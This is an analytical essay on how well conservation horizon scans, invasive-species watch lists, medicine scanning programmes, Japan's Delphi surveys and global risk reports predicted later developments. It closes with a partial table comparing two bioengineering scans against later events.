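The 2025 edition's most impressive example is the electric car. Sutherland and colleagues write that adoption "has far exceeded projections". They say that in 2015 people thought 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, but that electric cars made up about 5% of sales that year and 14% in 2022.

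The 2% refers to all cars on the road, and the 5% to new cars sold in one year. If a car stays in use for about 15 years, one year's sales replace about a fifteenth of the fleet, so a year in which 5% of sales are electric raises the electric share of the fleet by about a third of a percentage point. Reaching 2% by 2020 would have taken six such years, starting in 2015. Because electric sales were climbing during that period, most of those years fell well short of 5%, and the electric share of the fleet in 2020 must have been well below the 2% it had supposedly far exceeded.

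The 2% was also an "intergovernmental target" in the 2015 paper, not the panel's forecast. It appears there alongside a projection that 16–42% of cars and vans would be electric by 2050, depending on the price of oil. The panel itself judged that the market share of electric vehicles could expand considerably in five to ten years if governments supported them. The sales figures support that judgement, so the issue should count as a success, though a less impressive one than the look-back suggests.

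Sutherland and colleagues also appear to be wrong when they write, in the same passage, that in September 2024 Norway became the first country where more than half of private cars were electric. Electric cars overtook petrol cars that month, but each made up a little over a quarter of Norway's private cars, and diesel cars were more common than either.

The 2015 panel listed electric cars because of what they might do to wildlife, not because of their sales. Less exhaust would mean less nitrogen falling on meadows, which could help plants that grow best in poor soils, and quieter roads might help songbirds with low-pitched calls. The look-back confirms that electric cars have spread but doesn't report whether either effect followed.

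### Arctic fishing and pulse trawling

Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean is the best example of an averted issue in these look-backs. The 2016 panel warned that, as sea ice retreated, fishing fleets might move into waters where no rules applied. In 2021 an agreement between the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, came into force. It bars unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. Mongabay describes the danger as "partially averted".

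It meets the two conditions for an averted issue reasonably well. The threat was growing because the ice was retreating, and a specific action on record blocked it. Without the agreement, though, fleets might still have stayed away for years because the fish were too few or the voyage too costly. The verdict is also provisional, since the agreement's first term runs until 2037 and a party could leave or break it.

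The agreement also does not show that the scan influenced anyone. The five countries with Arctic coasts had signed a declaration against such fishing in July 2015, five months before the 2016 scan appeared, so the panel had picked a problem that diplomats were already working on. The warning still counts as accurate, but it gave governments no lead time.

The look-back omits pulse trawling, which was on the same list. In this method, a net sends electric pulses into the seabed to startle fish out of it. *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015) included it among its 15 topics, and the European Union banned it in 2021 after a long political fight. The issue was obscure to conservationists in 2015, so its inclusion has a good claim to be a success.

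This omission shows that some issues left out of the look-backs were not failures. It also shows why it is hard to classify an issue as "averted". A ban averts harm only if the banned practice was harmful, and supporters of pulse trawling argued that it disturbed the seabed less than the heavy chains it replaced. Someone who accepted that argument would say that the issue materialised as a political dispute and that the ban did some of the damage.

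### Artificial superintelligence

One surprising entry on the 2016 list was artificial superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The highlights of the 2026 paper single it out as an issue that "has undergone a rapid development". According to Sutherland and colleagues, the earlier panel had drawn attention to its potential applications and asked how environmental considerations were being addressed.

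The look-back's evidence concerns AI in general. Conservationists now use AI to identify species, process images and sound recordings, analyse data and draw maps, all jobs that people used to do. The paper warns that money may flow to large organisations that can work remotely, and that local knowledge and field skills may suffer as a result. These effects on conservation are real, but none of them requires superintelligence. The look-back in effect replaced a narrow, extreme issue with a much broader one and scored that instead.

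Whether the issue materialised therefore depends on how the evaluator reads the title. If it stands for a great increase in the power and reach of AI, the panel was right. In the 2024 edition, Sutherland and colleagues date the surge of interest and concern about AI to 2023, about seven years after the 2016 list was published. If the title is read literally, the issue is still open, though it looks far less remote than it did in 2015. An evaluator who had set a criterion in advance would have had to choose between these readings before seeing how AI developed.

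The panel deserves credit for choosing the subject when AI was, as Mongabay notes, a peripheral concern for conservation, but it is less clear that conservationists gained much from the warning. "Superintelligence" gave no indication that the first effects would be on wildlife cameras and sound recorders, or on which organisations received funding. The 2016 panel came closer with another issue on the same list, networks of cheap sound recorders that could detect illegal logging and hunting. It expected the volume of recordings to be the main obstacle, and AI has since made that volume much easier to handle. The two issues turned out to be connected, but the scan scores issues one at a time and had no step for identifying connections between them.

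Later panels treated AI more specifically. In the 2024 edition, four of the 96 submitted issues were about AI, and none passed the first screening. Two years later, three of the 15 published issues built on AI: small models that run on battery-powered sensors, chips that compute with light, and detailed simulations of real places. These are easier to check than superintelligence because each involves a specific device or use.

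The look-back also does not address the 2016 panel's question about the environment. Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, in the entry on optical chips, Sutherland and colleagues write that AI "currently demands large amounts of energy and water". That demand is a direct environmental effect that an evaluator could measure.

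## Watch lists that can be checked item by item

The dispute over artificial superintelligence exists because the title can mean several things. Watch lists of species or drugs mostly avoid this ambiguity, and ecologists and health agencies have kept such lists long enough to check them.

### Species expected to invade Great Britain

In April 2013, a panel met to rank the non-native species most likely to reach Great Britain within ten years, establish themselves and harm native wildlife. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes how 28 experts considered 591 species. They scored each from 1 to 5 for its likelihood of arriving, of establishing and of having an impact, then multiplied the three scores. They dropped species that scored below 3 on any of the three, which left 245. At the workshop, they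 cut these to 92 and could overrule the scores after discussion.

The panel unanimously ranked the quagga mussel first, a freshwater shellfish from the Black and Caspian Sea region that can take over lake and river beds. It sorted the next 29 species into three bands and left the other 62 unranked.

By the end of 2022, 31 of the 92 listed species had arrived. In *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026) checked each species against wildlife databases and the literature. They knew of no earlier systematic test of the method.

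| Rank in 2013 | Species | Arrived by end of 2022 | Of which established | Of which eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 2 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 1 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 | 0 |
| Unranked | 62 | 15 (24%) | 4 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 31 (34%) | 9 | 3 |

The ranking helped predict which species would arrive. Sixteen of the top 30 did, against 15 of the 62 unranked species, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But nearly all of the panel's skill was in the top ten, all of which arrived except the round goby, a fish. Species ranked 11 to 30 arrived 35% of the time, too close to the 24% for unranked species to show that the panel could tell the two groups apart.

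The scores also provide a rough check of calibration. The panel gave 46 species the top score for arrival, meaning "very likely", and 22 of them arrived (48%). Nine of the other 46 species arrived (20%). The panel never attached percentages to its scale, so the 48% rate isn't strictly an error, but anyone who read "very likely" as 80% or 90% would have expected far too many arrivals.

### Arrival, establishment and harm

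Arrival was an easy criterion to meet, because an animal only had to be at large in the wild. An escaped pet could count, and the 31 arrivals include the raccoon, striped skunk and snapping turtle. One entry rests on a sighting of a lionfish that nobody caught or identified to species. Nineteen of the 31 had also been found in Britain before 2013 without establishing populations, so most of the panel's successes were predictions that a species would arrive again. Peyton and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a species with an earlier British record had a 52% chance of arriving, compared with 23% for a species without one.

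The panel had set out to find species that would also establish themselves and do damage. Nobody measured damage, and only nine of the 92 species (10%) have established themselves, or 12 (13%) counting the three that officials eradicated. The evaluation's table lists three eradications, but its text mentions four.

The evaluators counted the veined rapa whelk as a success for the 2013 panel because someone reported it in 2015. Ten years later, the panel for Britain's third list, presented in Roy, Rorke and colleagues' *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (2025), agreed that there was no evidence of a self-sustaining population. The whelk is therefore on the new list too, as the National Biodiversity Network's *UK watchlist of potential invasive species updated* reports. Both decisions are defensible because the tests differed, with the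 evaluators asking about arrival and the new panel about establishment.

The yellow-legged hornet, which preys on honeybees, is a stronger example of an averted threat than Arctic fishing. Observers first recorded it in Britain in 2016, and teams had destroyed 109 nests by 2023, so we know that the threat was real and that people acted against it. It is less clear how much credit the list deserves. Peyton and colleagues write that officials used it to develop their alert system for the hornet, but Roy and colleagues reported in 2014 that the same officials had already coordinated contingency plans after hearing that the hornet had reached France.

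### Arrivals that nobody listed

Another 112 non-native species reached Britain in the same decade, so the list contained 31 of 143 arrivals (22%). That figure understates coverage, because the panel wanted only harmful species and many of the 112 are probably harmless. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of them may do damage and that another 22 were uncertain. On that basis, coverage was between 40% (31 of 77), if all the uncertain species prove harmful, and 56% (31 of 55), if none do. This range is rough because the reviewers knew things the panel did not know in 2013.

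Earlier British lists left out some species that later arrived, such as the blood cockle, and the 2025 panel wanted someone to find out why. Peyton and colleagues suggest that in 2013 there may have been no information on the harm a species does or on how it travels, or no specialist in its group on the panel. A lack of information on harm would have kept a species off the list, because the panel accepted only species with good evidence of damage to wildlife. It therefore listed no parasitoids (insects whose larvae kill the host they feed on), although it thought their effects could be far-reaching.

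People are also more likely to detect listed species, because they look for them. The greater white-toothed shrew had reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed. Other unlisted species may be present but undetected, which would make the true coverage lower.

The evaluation doesn't report how many of the 499 species that the panel considered but did not list have arrived, so listed and unlisted species can't be compared. An evaluator could find the number in the same databases. Elsewhere in Europe, the evidence consists of scattered successes. Peyton and colleagues mention at least four arrivals from the lists for Cyprus and two each from those for Ireland and Italy, but they don't give the totals needed to calculate a hit rate.

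### Whether this is horizon scanning at all

Some invasion scientists object to calling these rankings horizon scans. Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, argues that ranking known species is "environmental scanning", a survey of existing data for threats likely to appear within about five years. He says a horizon scan looks for weak signals of issues that may emerge over 10 to 20 years, and does not try to name species.

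The dates of the British arrivals support him. The panel was looking ten years ahead, but 17 of the 31 species had turned up by the end of 2015, less than three years after the workshop. Three of the records date from 2013, before the list was published. Hulme points out that the quagga mussel appeared five months after publication, and that the red imported fire ant was already established in Sicily when a European panel published its warning.

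His more serious objection is that panels usually draw their candidates from databases of species that have already invaded somewhere. More than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing outside their native range, though Peyton and colleagues cite a lower figure, 25% of invasive species. Some invaders are therefore missing from the databases, and better scoring cannot add them to the list.

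Nine arrivals out of ten is a good record for ranking known invaders, but it gives little evidence about whether a panel could spot a threat with no precedent. Short notice can still be enough to act on, as it was for the hornet.

### Medicines on their way to patients

In health care, horizon scans usually cover products that companies are already testing. England's Innovation Observatory looks for medicines approaching a licence and sends a briefing on each to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for them. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* follows the 693 "topics" (each one medicine for one condition) that the Observatory sent between April 2017 and October 2021.

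| Status in November 2021 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Guidance published | 70 |
| Appraisal in progress | 133 |
| Appraisal proposed | 149 |
| Scope still under discussion | 137 |
| Returned to the Observatory for monitoring | 27 |
| Suspended or terminated | 137 |
| Not prioritised by NICE | 40 |

NICE prioritised 94% of the topics, which shows that the Observatory understood what NICE wanted, but doesn't establish that the medicines mattered. The 10% with published guidance is not a success rate, because many topics were too recent to have finished. The Observatory sent its briefings 17 to 20 months before the expected licence, and an appraisal takes at least 245 days from formal referral. A medicine notified in late 2020 and on schedule would still have been unlicensed when the topics were counted. If the suspended topics never resume, the final share with guidance could be anywhere from 10%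 to 74%.

Topics most often dropped out because the company had withdrawn its licence application or had decided not to send NICE any evidence. The next most common reason was a problem with a trial, usually that the drug had missed its main goal. The pandemic delayed some topics, others fell outside NICE's remit or timetable, and for 9% the reason was unknown. Most of the 27 topics that went back for monitoring had reached NICE too early. One topic in five was suspended or terminated, so a scanner should expect companies to make late decisions, although the researchers call these "wild cards", a term for rare and disruptive surprises.

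Sweden's system provides the best evidence on coverage. *Did we see it Coming*, the journal version of the evaluation by Eriksson, von Euler and colleagues, reports that the system had identified all 21 new medicines that later sold heavily and had chosen 16 of them for an early report. Its coverage was 76% and its hit rate 22.5%, compared with 86% and 25% in the 2018 version, which these figures replace. By the newer count, the medicines it chose were about eight times as likely as the others to become big sellers, down from about 15 times.

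The losses all came at the selection stage, and at least some were deliberate. For example, staff passed over two hepatitis C drugs because they had already covered a similar one. But the notice was short, with half of the Swedish reports coming out less than three months before the medicine received its licence.

Spain's programme, which covers devices, tests and other non-drug technologies, seems to have given more notice. In *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) counted 338 technologies that the programme identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of its main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, always three years after the programme first identified them. A full assessment shows that officials were interested in a technology, which is weaker evidence than sales.

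Scanners find it harder to predict when a medicine will arrive. In *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016) found that only 24% of companies' predicted dates for drugs licensed in Europe between 2009 and 2013 were right to within a month, and more than half were too early. The English scanning centre had a company's prediction for 123 of the 194 drugs.

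The table in that study shows that 17 of the 63 predictions made within two years of the licence (27%) were accurate, compared with 20% of earlier predictions. The abstract says almost two-thirds of the predictions made in those two years were accurate, but two-thirds is the share of all accurate predictions that were made in that period. Waiting therefore improved the dates much less than the abstract suggests. The study also covers only drugs that obtained a licence, so it leaves out every prediction for a drug that never reached the market.

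### Why watch lists should be easier

A panel can count its candidates when they are species or medicines, but nobody can list every development that might affect nature. There were 591 species to consider in Britain and 253 new medicines in Sweden.

The candidates also arrive by known routes. Most of the medicines that reached published guidance in England already had a licence for another condition. Species come in with ships, plants and pets, usually from nearby. Of the 31 species that reached Britain, only the brown marmorated stink bug had no earlier record in Britain or the neighbouring countries. A species was more likely to arrive if it had already reached more of those countries.

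The forecasts also cover a short period, which leaves less time for a new technology or a change of policy to make them wrong. The outcomes are usually recorded in a register kept for other purposes.

Even so, the hit rates are no higher than in conservation. About a third of the British species arrived, and the review of the 2009 conservation scan put a third of its topics in the group with the greatest effects. This is partly because a list of 92 includes many weaker candidates that a list of 15 would leave out. The tests also differ, and the conservation reviewers had more room for judgement. The clear advantage of watch lists is that an outsider can verify the result.

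The scans' advantage is smaller when they predict effects rather than arrivals. Nine of the top ten species reached Britain, but only two have become established there. Sweden's horizon scanners knew about every new medicine, yet fewer than a quarter of those they chose became big sellers.

### Which AI questions are similar

Some questions about AI have the same features. A panel could ask whether any model will exceed a stated score on a named test by a given date, or whether a particular law will be in force. It could also ask when a model that anyone can download will match a capability the best private models already have. That last question is like predicting the arrival of a species from France, because the capability exists, the developers who might spread it are few enough to list, and the wait is probably short. Hulme illustrates how precise the wording can be by asking whether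 foot-and-mouth disease will establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by 31 December 2025.

Named AI products are easy to list but are a less promising subject, because companies can delay, merge or cancel them for reasons outsiders don't see, as drug companies do with their drugs.

Predictions about crimes committed with AI can be checked only in part. An evaluator can count cases of fraud that used a cloned voice, but many victims will not know how the criminals deceived them, and the count will rise when the police start looking for such cases. A panel would also need to ask separately about the stages that the species lists combined: when the technique first works, when criminals use it routinely and when losses pass a stated sum.

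The largest AI risks have almost none of these features. No register would record the date when people lost control of advanced AI systems, or when a few companies came to hold too much power. Experts disagree about how either might happen, and there is no neighbouring country where either already has. A good record on watch lists is therefore weak evidence that a panel can judge such risks.

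## How long-range Delphi forecasts turned out

Delphi forecasts that give dates often look 20 or 30 years ahead across whole fields of technology, so they resemble the open-ended issues in a horizon scan more than watch lists do. Several researchers have tallied the outcomes of old forecasts of this kind.

### Two panels in health care

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, defend Delphi-style scoring by citing a long-term health-sector forecast that proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues, a figure from a 2011 case study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. Kemp and colleagues don't say how far ahead the panel was looking or how accuracy was judged, so readers can't tell whether an event that came ten years late would have counted as accurate. The sample is also small, so the 78% accuracy rate has a wide 95% interval, from 55% to 91%.

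In 1987, Parente asked 50 licensed professionals whether and when each of 31 scenarios would occur in cognitive rehabilitation therapy, which helps people recover abilities such as memory and attention after a brain injury. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked the answers against national statistics. They also asked 12 other professionals, most of whom were already practising in 1987, when the remaining events had happened.

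The 1987 panel correctly predicted whether a scenario would occur about 80% of the time, and its dates were accurate to within one to five years. Its mistakes tended to be false positives, events it expected that never happened.

Like a scan's hit rate, the 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 25 of the 31 scenarios occurred, answering "yes" to every question would have scored 81%. The dates also rely partly on the memories of 12 people, and Parente was checking his own forecast.

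### Japan's national surveys

Japan has by far the largest record. Its government has surveyed experts on the next 30 years of science and technology about every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the work since the fifth survey. Each of the first five surveys drew between 1,316 and 2,482 responses. The experts estimated when each of hundreds of "topics", short statements such as "Development of an HIV vaccine", would come true. The published forecast is the median estimate for each topic.

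Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in those five surveys had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) splits the figure by grade. The table combines the Institute's percentages, assessed about 20 years after each survey, with Yokoo's topic counts.

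| Survey published | Topics | Year graded | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the 70% comes from topics that were only partially realised. The 1992 survey's success rate is 68% with these topics included and 10% without them. This gap is much wider than in the review of the 2009 conservation scan, where the corresponding rates were 73% and 33%.

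The panels graded each survey before its 30-year forecast period ended, so some topics were not yet due. Yokoo found that the share of topics fully realised grows over time, but that about 30% stay unrealised however long the graders wait.

The later surveys had harder questions, so the fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't show that Japan's experts got worse. The institute found that topics the experts expected fairly soon, which come true more often, made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. The later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to grade, so panels often chose "partially realised".

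Forecasts about the environment, safety, health and life science did well if partial successes are counted. Those about information and communication technology often came fully true, while those about transport and energy did badly on either measure. Forecasts on topics the experts had rated unimportant usually came true less often, with some exceptions in information technology.

Technical difficulty was the most common reason that forecast topics went unrealised. In medicine and health, it accounted for more than 75% of the unrealised topics. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. In communications, alternative technologies accounted for about 30% of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys.

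The Institute for Future Engineering has since assessed 1,596 more topics, nearly all from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found about 70% fully or partially realised. Its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a more careful procedure, in which staff first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they could not settle to a network of experts, and finally had experienced forecasters review the results. The similar rate suggests that the earlier graders did not just make up the successes they reported, but the new figure also includes partial successes.

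### How generous the graders were

According to NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010), the twelve panels preparing a new survey also graded the first five. Each panel did this at a January 2010 meeting where it also had to review the new survey's first results. The five surveys contained 4,320 topics, so if the panels regraded them all, each had an average of 360 to grade, though members may have done much of the work beforehand.

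The members chose the grades by joint discussion, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010). Unlike participants in a Delphi exercise, they did not grade separately, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed.

A topic counted as partially realised if some of its content had come true, or if it had come true on one reading but not on others. The second condition made vaguely worded topics more likely to count. The 2023 assessment went further, with a category for unclearly defined topics that had come true to some degree.

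Some of the partial credit is hard to defend. Experts in the 1992 survey expected that in 2016 human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget, through natural energy, less waste heat and less heat build-up in the atmosphere. The graders called this partially realised at the end of 2009, when carbon dioxide was at a record level and still rising. They gave the same grade to artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process.

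The graders were also inconsistent. The 1971 survey forecast a comprehensive traffic control system for cities of more than a million people, which Yokoo lists as unrealised. The 1982 version was harder to meet because it required such systems to be in wide use in cities of more than half a million, yet the graders rated it "partially realised".

A topic could be marked as a failure because of its narrow wording, even when it arguably deserved credit. The 1992 panel expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system that could also carry data, to reach almost every country by 2004. The graders marked this as a failure because an alternative technology had arrived, although people got worldwide digital connections through the internet. A 1987 topic on electronic newspapers failed for "low needs" because it specified delivery by broadcast signal, although readers now subscribe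 to newspapers online.

So the grading erred in both directions, but partial credit affects far more topics than these errors do. The range from 10% to 68% is a fairer summary of the 1992 survey than any single rate.

### Whether and when

The Japanese 70% figure does not measure how accurate the forecast dates were. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came true. A topic forecast for 1980 that came true in 2005 could still count as fully realised.

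Many dates were wrong. Preventing the spread of cancer within the body is the clearest case of a forecast that kept slipping:

| Survey | Forecast year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

The later surveys give two years because experts in two fields answered the same question. In the ninth survey, in 2010, experts expected a preventive drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. After more than 30 years of forecasts, experts still placed the goal about as far away as they had at the start. A forecast that always lies 15 to 20 years ahead mostly shows that experts think a problem is solvable but don't yet know how to solve it.

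Cloning, by contrast, came sooner than some of the experts forecast. The 1971 panel's forecast looks good, since it expected scientists to be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. But the experts in the sixth survey, questioned just before the announcement, gave a median date of 2015 for cloning livestock from body cells. Dolly had been born in July 1996, so she was probably already alive when they answered.

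In the Japanese version of the article, Yokoo concludes that the 1971 date should be taken to mean only that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. Yokoo also blames the use of a median for hiding the views of a far-sighted minority and making breakthroughs hard to predict.

Many biology topics came true early. In the 1992 survey, the experts expected 46 life-science topics to come true after 2010, and the graders judged that 29 of them (63%) had done so at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true early. Like the overall rate, this evidence is weaker because it counts partial realisations. The graders found 13 topics in the 1992 survey that had come true more than five years early, all of them only partially.

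The second round of questions also changes the forecast dates, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the second round moved the forecast two or three years later for about 20% of topics and often narrowed the spread of answers.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) covered technology forecasts in general and found that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts that got the date wrong were as likely to be too early as too late, so a reader can't correct an expert's date by adding a few years.

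Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology were more accurate than other forecasts, but their data did not show why. The high rate of full realisation for information technology forecasts in Japan is consistent with this. Both results concern what the technology would do, but harm also depends on who uses it and how others respond.

### Forecasts that nobody checks

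Most old forecasts are never reviewed. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) lists several reasons. Many forecasts belong to clients who keep them private, others become obsolete when conditions change, and clients act on a forecast when they receive it, so they have little reason to look back.

The forecasts that get reviewed are unlikely to be typical, because researchers have more reason to revisit predictions that seem to have held up than ones that plainly failed. This is a concern for the two health-care results, which come from small studies involving the same researcher. It is much less of a concern for Japan's surveys, because NISTEP keeps every survey and assesses them in turn.

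One unfavourable review is *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), for which researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Eight years was too short to settle any long-range predictions, but the contributors had less reason than an outside critic to be harsh.

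### What carries over to scans without dates

A conservation scan asks its panel a question closer to "whether" than "when", and experts answer "whether" better. But the fact that 70% of Japan's topics materialised is not enough reason to expect the same share of a conservation scan's issues to do so.

The topics in Japan's surveys were mostly goals that scientists and companies were already working towards. For the ninth survey, NISTEP told its panels to choose mainly topics they considered achievable by 2040, so the selection favoured success. A horizon scan has no such rule, and its familiarity filter has the opposite effect. NISTEP also told respondents to assume that the next 30 years would bring no world war and no natural disaster large enough to overturn the economy and society. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting solar cells, but it excludes some of the shocks that a horizon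 scan is meant to find.

Leaving out dates doesn't remove the problem of timing, because the evaluator still has to apply a deadline. Suppose the deadline is ten years and an issue seems likely to materialise in year seven, give or take five years. It could arrive as late as year twelve, so a sound judgement that it would happen could count as a failure at year ten. The Japanese Delphi topics had up to 30 years, and often longer, to come true. An evaluator can reduce this problem by scoring the same list twice, for example after ten years and again after 20, and reporting both results.

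Some scans offer rough dates instead. Kemp and colleagues grouped their issues into those most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, and after more than ten, as the 2017 bioengineering scan had done. The 2017 panel put adaptable vaccine and drug technologies for new pandemics in the last group. Less than three years later, developers were using vaccine platforms designed for influenza, SARS and Ebola against COVID-19. The panel had picked an important issue, but a health ministry following its timeline would have left that issue until last.

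## What the panels missed

To find what a scan missed, an evaluator has to list the major developments that occurred, using a source unconnected with the scan, because checking only the scan's own list cannot reveal what was left out. Suitable sources include regulators' approvals, new laws, insurance losses and a journal's annual review of its field. To calculate coverage, the evaluator then checks each development against the scan lists published before it, reading the full text of each listed issue as well as its title.

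A development can drop out of a scan at several points, and the remedy depends on where it happened.

| Kind of miss | What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | It fell outside the scope, or the panel considered it too well known | A separate list of known risks |
| Never submitted | Nobody proposed it | Consulting more people, or different ones |
| Voted out | Somebody proposed it, but it scored too low | A longer final list, or more discussion before the first cut |
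| Too vague | It was on the list, in a form that gave readers little to act on | Narrower wording |

An evaluator needs the long list of candidate issues to tell whether a panel voted a development out or never received it. The 2017 bioengineering scan scored 70 issues, but its paper names only a few of those the panel rejected. For the 2020 scan, Kemp and colleagues published every participant's anonymised scores, so anyone can check what that panel turned down.

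When a panel left out a development because the rules excluded it, the omission is not evidence of poor judgement. It still matters to a reader who assumes that the list covers everything serious, so an evaluator can report coverage both with and without the excluded developments.

### COVID-19 and the conservation scans

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted conservation by cutting income from wildlife tourism and interrupting fieldwork, and illegal activity in protected areas increased.

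The conservation lists mentioned disease before 2020, but mostly in wildlife. The 2014 and 2015 lists covered diseases of snakes, amphibians and corals, and the 2018 list included dormant bacteria and viruses in thawing permafrost. None of these entries described a human pandemic that would stop people travelling.

Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues write in *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues* that a pandemic would not have qualified as novel because the risk was well known. They add that societies had largely dismissed the risk and failed to prepare for it.

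The organisers asked the panel for that year's issues in March 2020, when the pandemic was already under way. The panel scored 97 issues, and none of the 15 it published was directly about COVID-19. The paper mentions several candidates, including lost tourism, weaker environmental regulation and plastic waste from protective equipment, but says that society was already acting on or debating them. A year later, the panel did not consider the pandemic as an issue, and *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2022*, by Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues, mentions it only as background to the scan.

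By the organisers' reasoning, the pandemic was too familiar to list either before or after it happened. Because the panel excluded known risks, the omission is weak evidence that its members lacked foresight. But the organisers gave this explanation after the event, and only the earlier long lists could show whether anyone had proposed a pandemic and the panel had rejected it.

The explanation is also less convincing for the pandemic's consequences than for the pandemic itself. Conservationists knew that pandemics happen, but it is much less clear that they had considered what a national park would do if it lost its visitors, and their money, for a year. An issue about parks' dependence on visitors' money might have passed the familiarity filter in 2018, and it would have given park managers something specific to plan for.

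Funding cuts raised the same problem in the 2026 scan, which excluded all six issues about them as already well known. Some of the consequences were less obvious. Sutherland and colleagues point out that losing money for fieldwork could make conservationists more dependent on satellite data, just as several programmes that sustain those data have ended. Many readers may not have noticed this specific problem, but it appears only in the paper's closing discussion. To find out whether the scans gave any warning of the cuts themselves, an evaluator would have to check the lists from before the cuts began.

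### Where pandemics stood in the Global Risks Reports

The World Economic Forum's annual report ranks known risks, so pandemics were within its scope. According to *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), the 2006 edition warned of a "lethal flu" that global travel would help to spread, with severe damage to tourism, manufacturing and retail supply chains. The 2007 edition included a pandemic scenario in which false information made the crisis worse.

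The rankings were less steady. Pandemics were among the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008, then dropped out. Infectious diseases came second in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and were outside the top five again from 2016 to 2019. *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*, in the trade magazine StrategicRisk, attributes the later decline to growing concern about the climate, including the hurricanes of 2017. It counts 2015 as the only year infectious disease reached the top five, overlooking 2007 and 2008, when the category was called "pandemics".

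The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2020* that January, as COVID-19 was beginning to spread. Survey respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth of 30 risks by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. Environmental risks took the top five places for likelihood. The health chapter warned that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. But it also suggested that health systems already had "a blueprint to mitigate them" and needed only to pay enough attention, which it said was not true of newer problems such as the growth of chronic disease.

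A year later, infectious diseases ranked first by impact and fourth by likelihood. The World Economic Forum's press release, *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021), called a pandemic "something this report has been highlighting since 2006". The reports' text supports that claim, but a government that set its priorities by the 2020 impact ranking would have put nine other risks ahead of infectious disease.

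One pandemic doesn't prove that the 2020 respondents were wrong about likelihood. They rated it from 1 to 5 instead of giving probabilities, and an event that is unlikely in any given decade will still happen in some decades. Their impact rating looks harder to defend. In the terms above, this miss most resembles a panel voting an issue out, because the respondents knew about the risk but ranked it too low to attract much attention.

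### Ten developments in bioengineering

The two bioengineering scans, published in November 2017 and May 2020, allow a broader check. Each listed 20 issues, and enough has happened since to compare them with events.

Bioengineering has no agreed register of major developments. The ten in the table below all occurred between 2018 and 2025, and each meets at least one of three tests:

- It was the first approval, or the first use in people, of a new kind of product.
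- It won a Nobel Prize.
- It was a formal action by governments, or a public warning by a large group of scientists.

Many other events would pass these tests. The ones used here were chosen from general knowledge of the field, with both lists already in view, whereas a proper audit would take its events from an independent source. The results therefore illustrate the method and give only a rough idea of coverage.

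"Listed" means an issue's text described the development fairly closely. "Not listed" means the published papers don't show whether anyone submitted it.

| Development | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Birth of gene-edited babies announced (2018) | Listed, under human genome editing | Had already happened |
| First mRNA vaccines authorised (2020) | Too vague, under platforms for pandemics | Not listed |
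| First sale of cultivated meat (2020) | Not listed | Not listed |
| First gene-edited pig heart in a living patient (2022) | Not listed | Listed, under pig organs |
| English law eases rules for gene-edited crops (2023) | Voted out | Too vague, under crops for changing climates |
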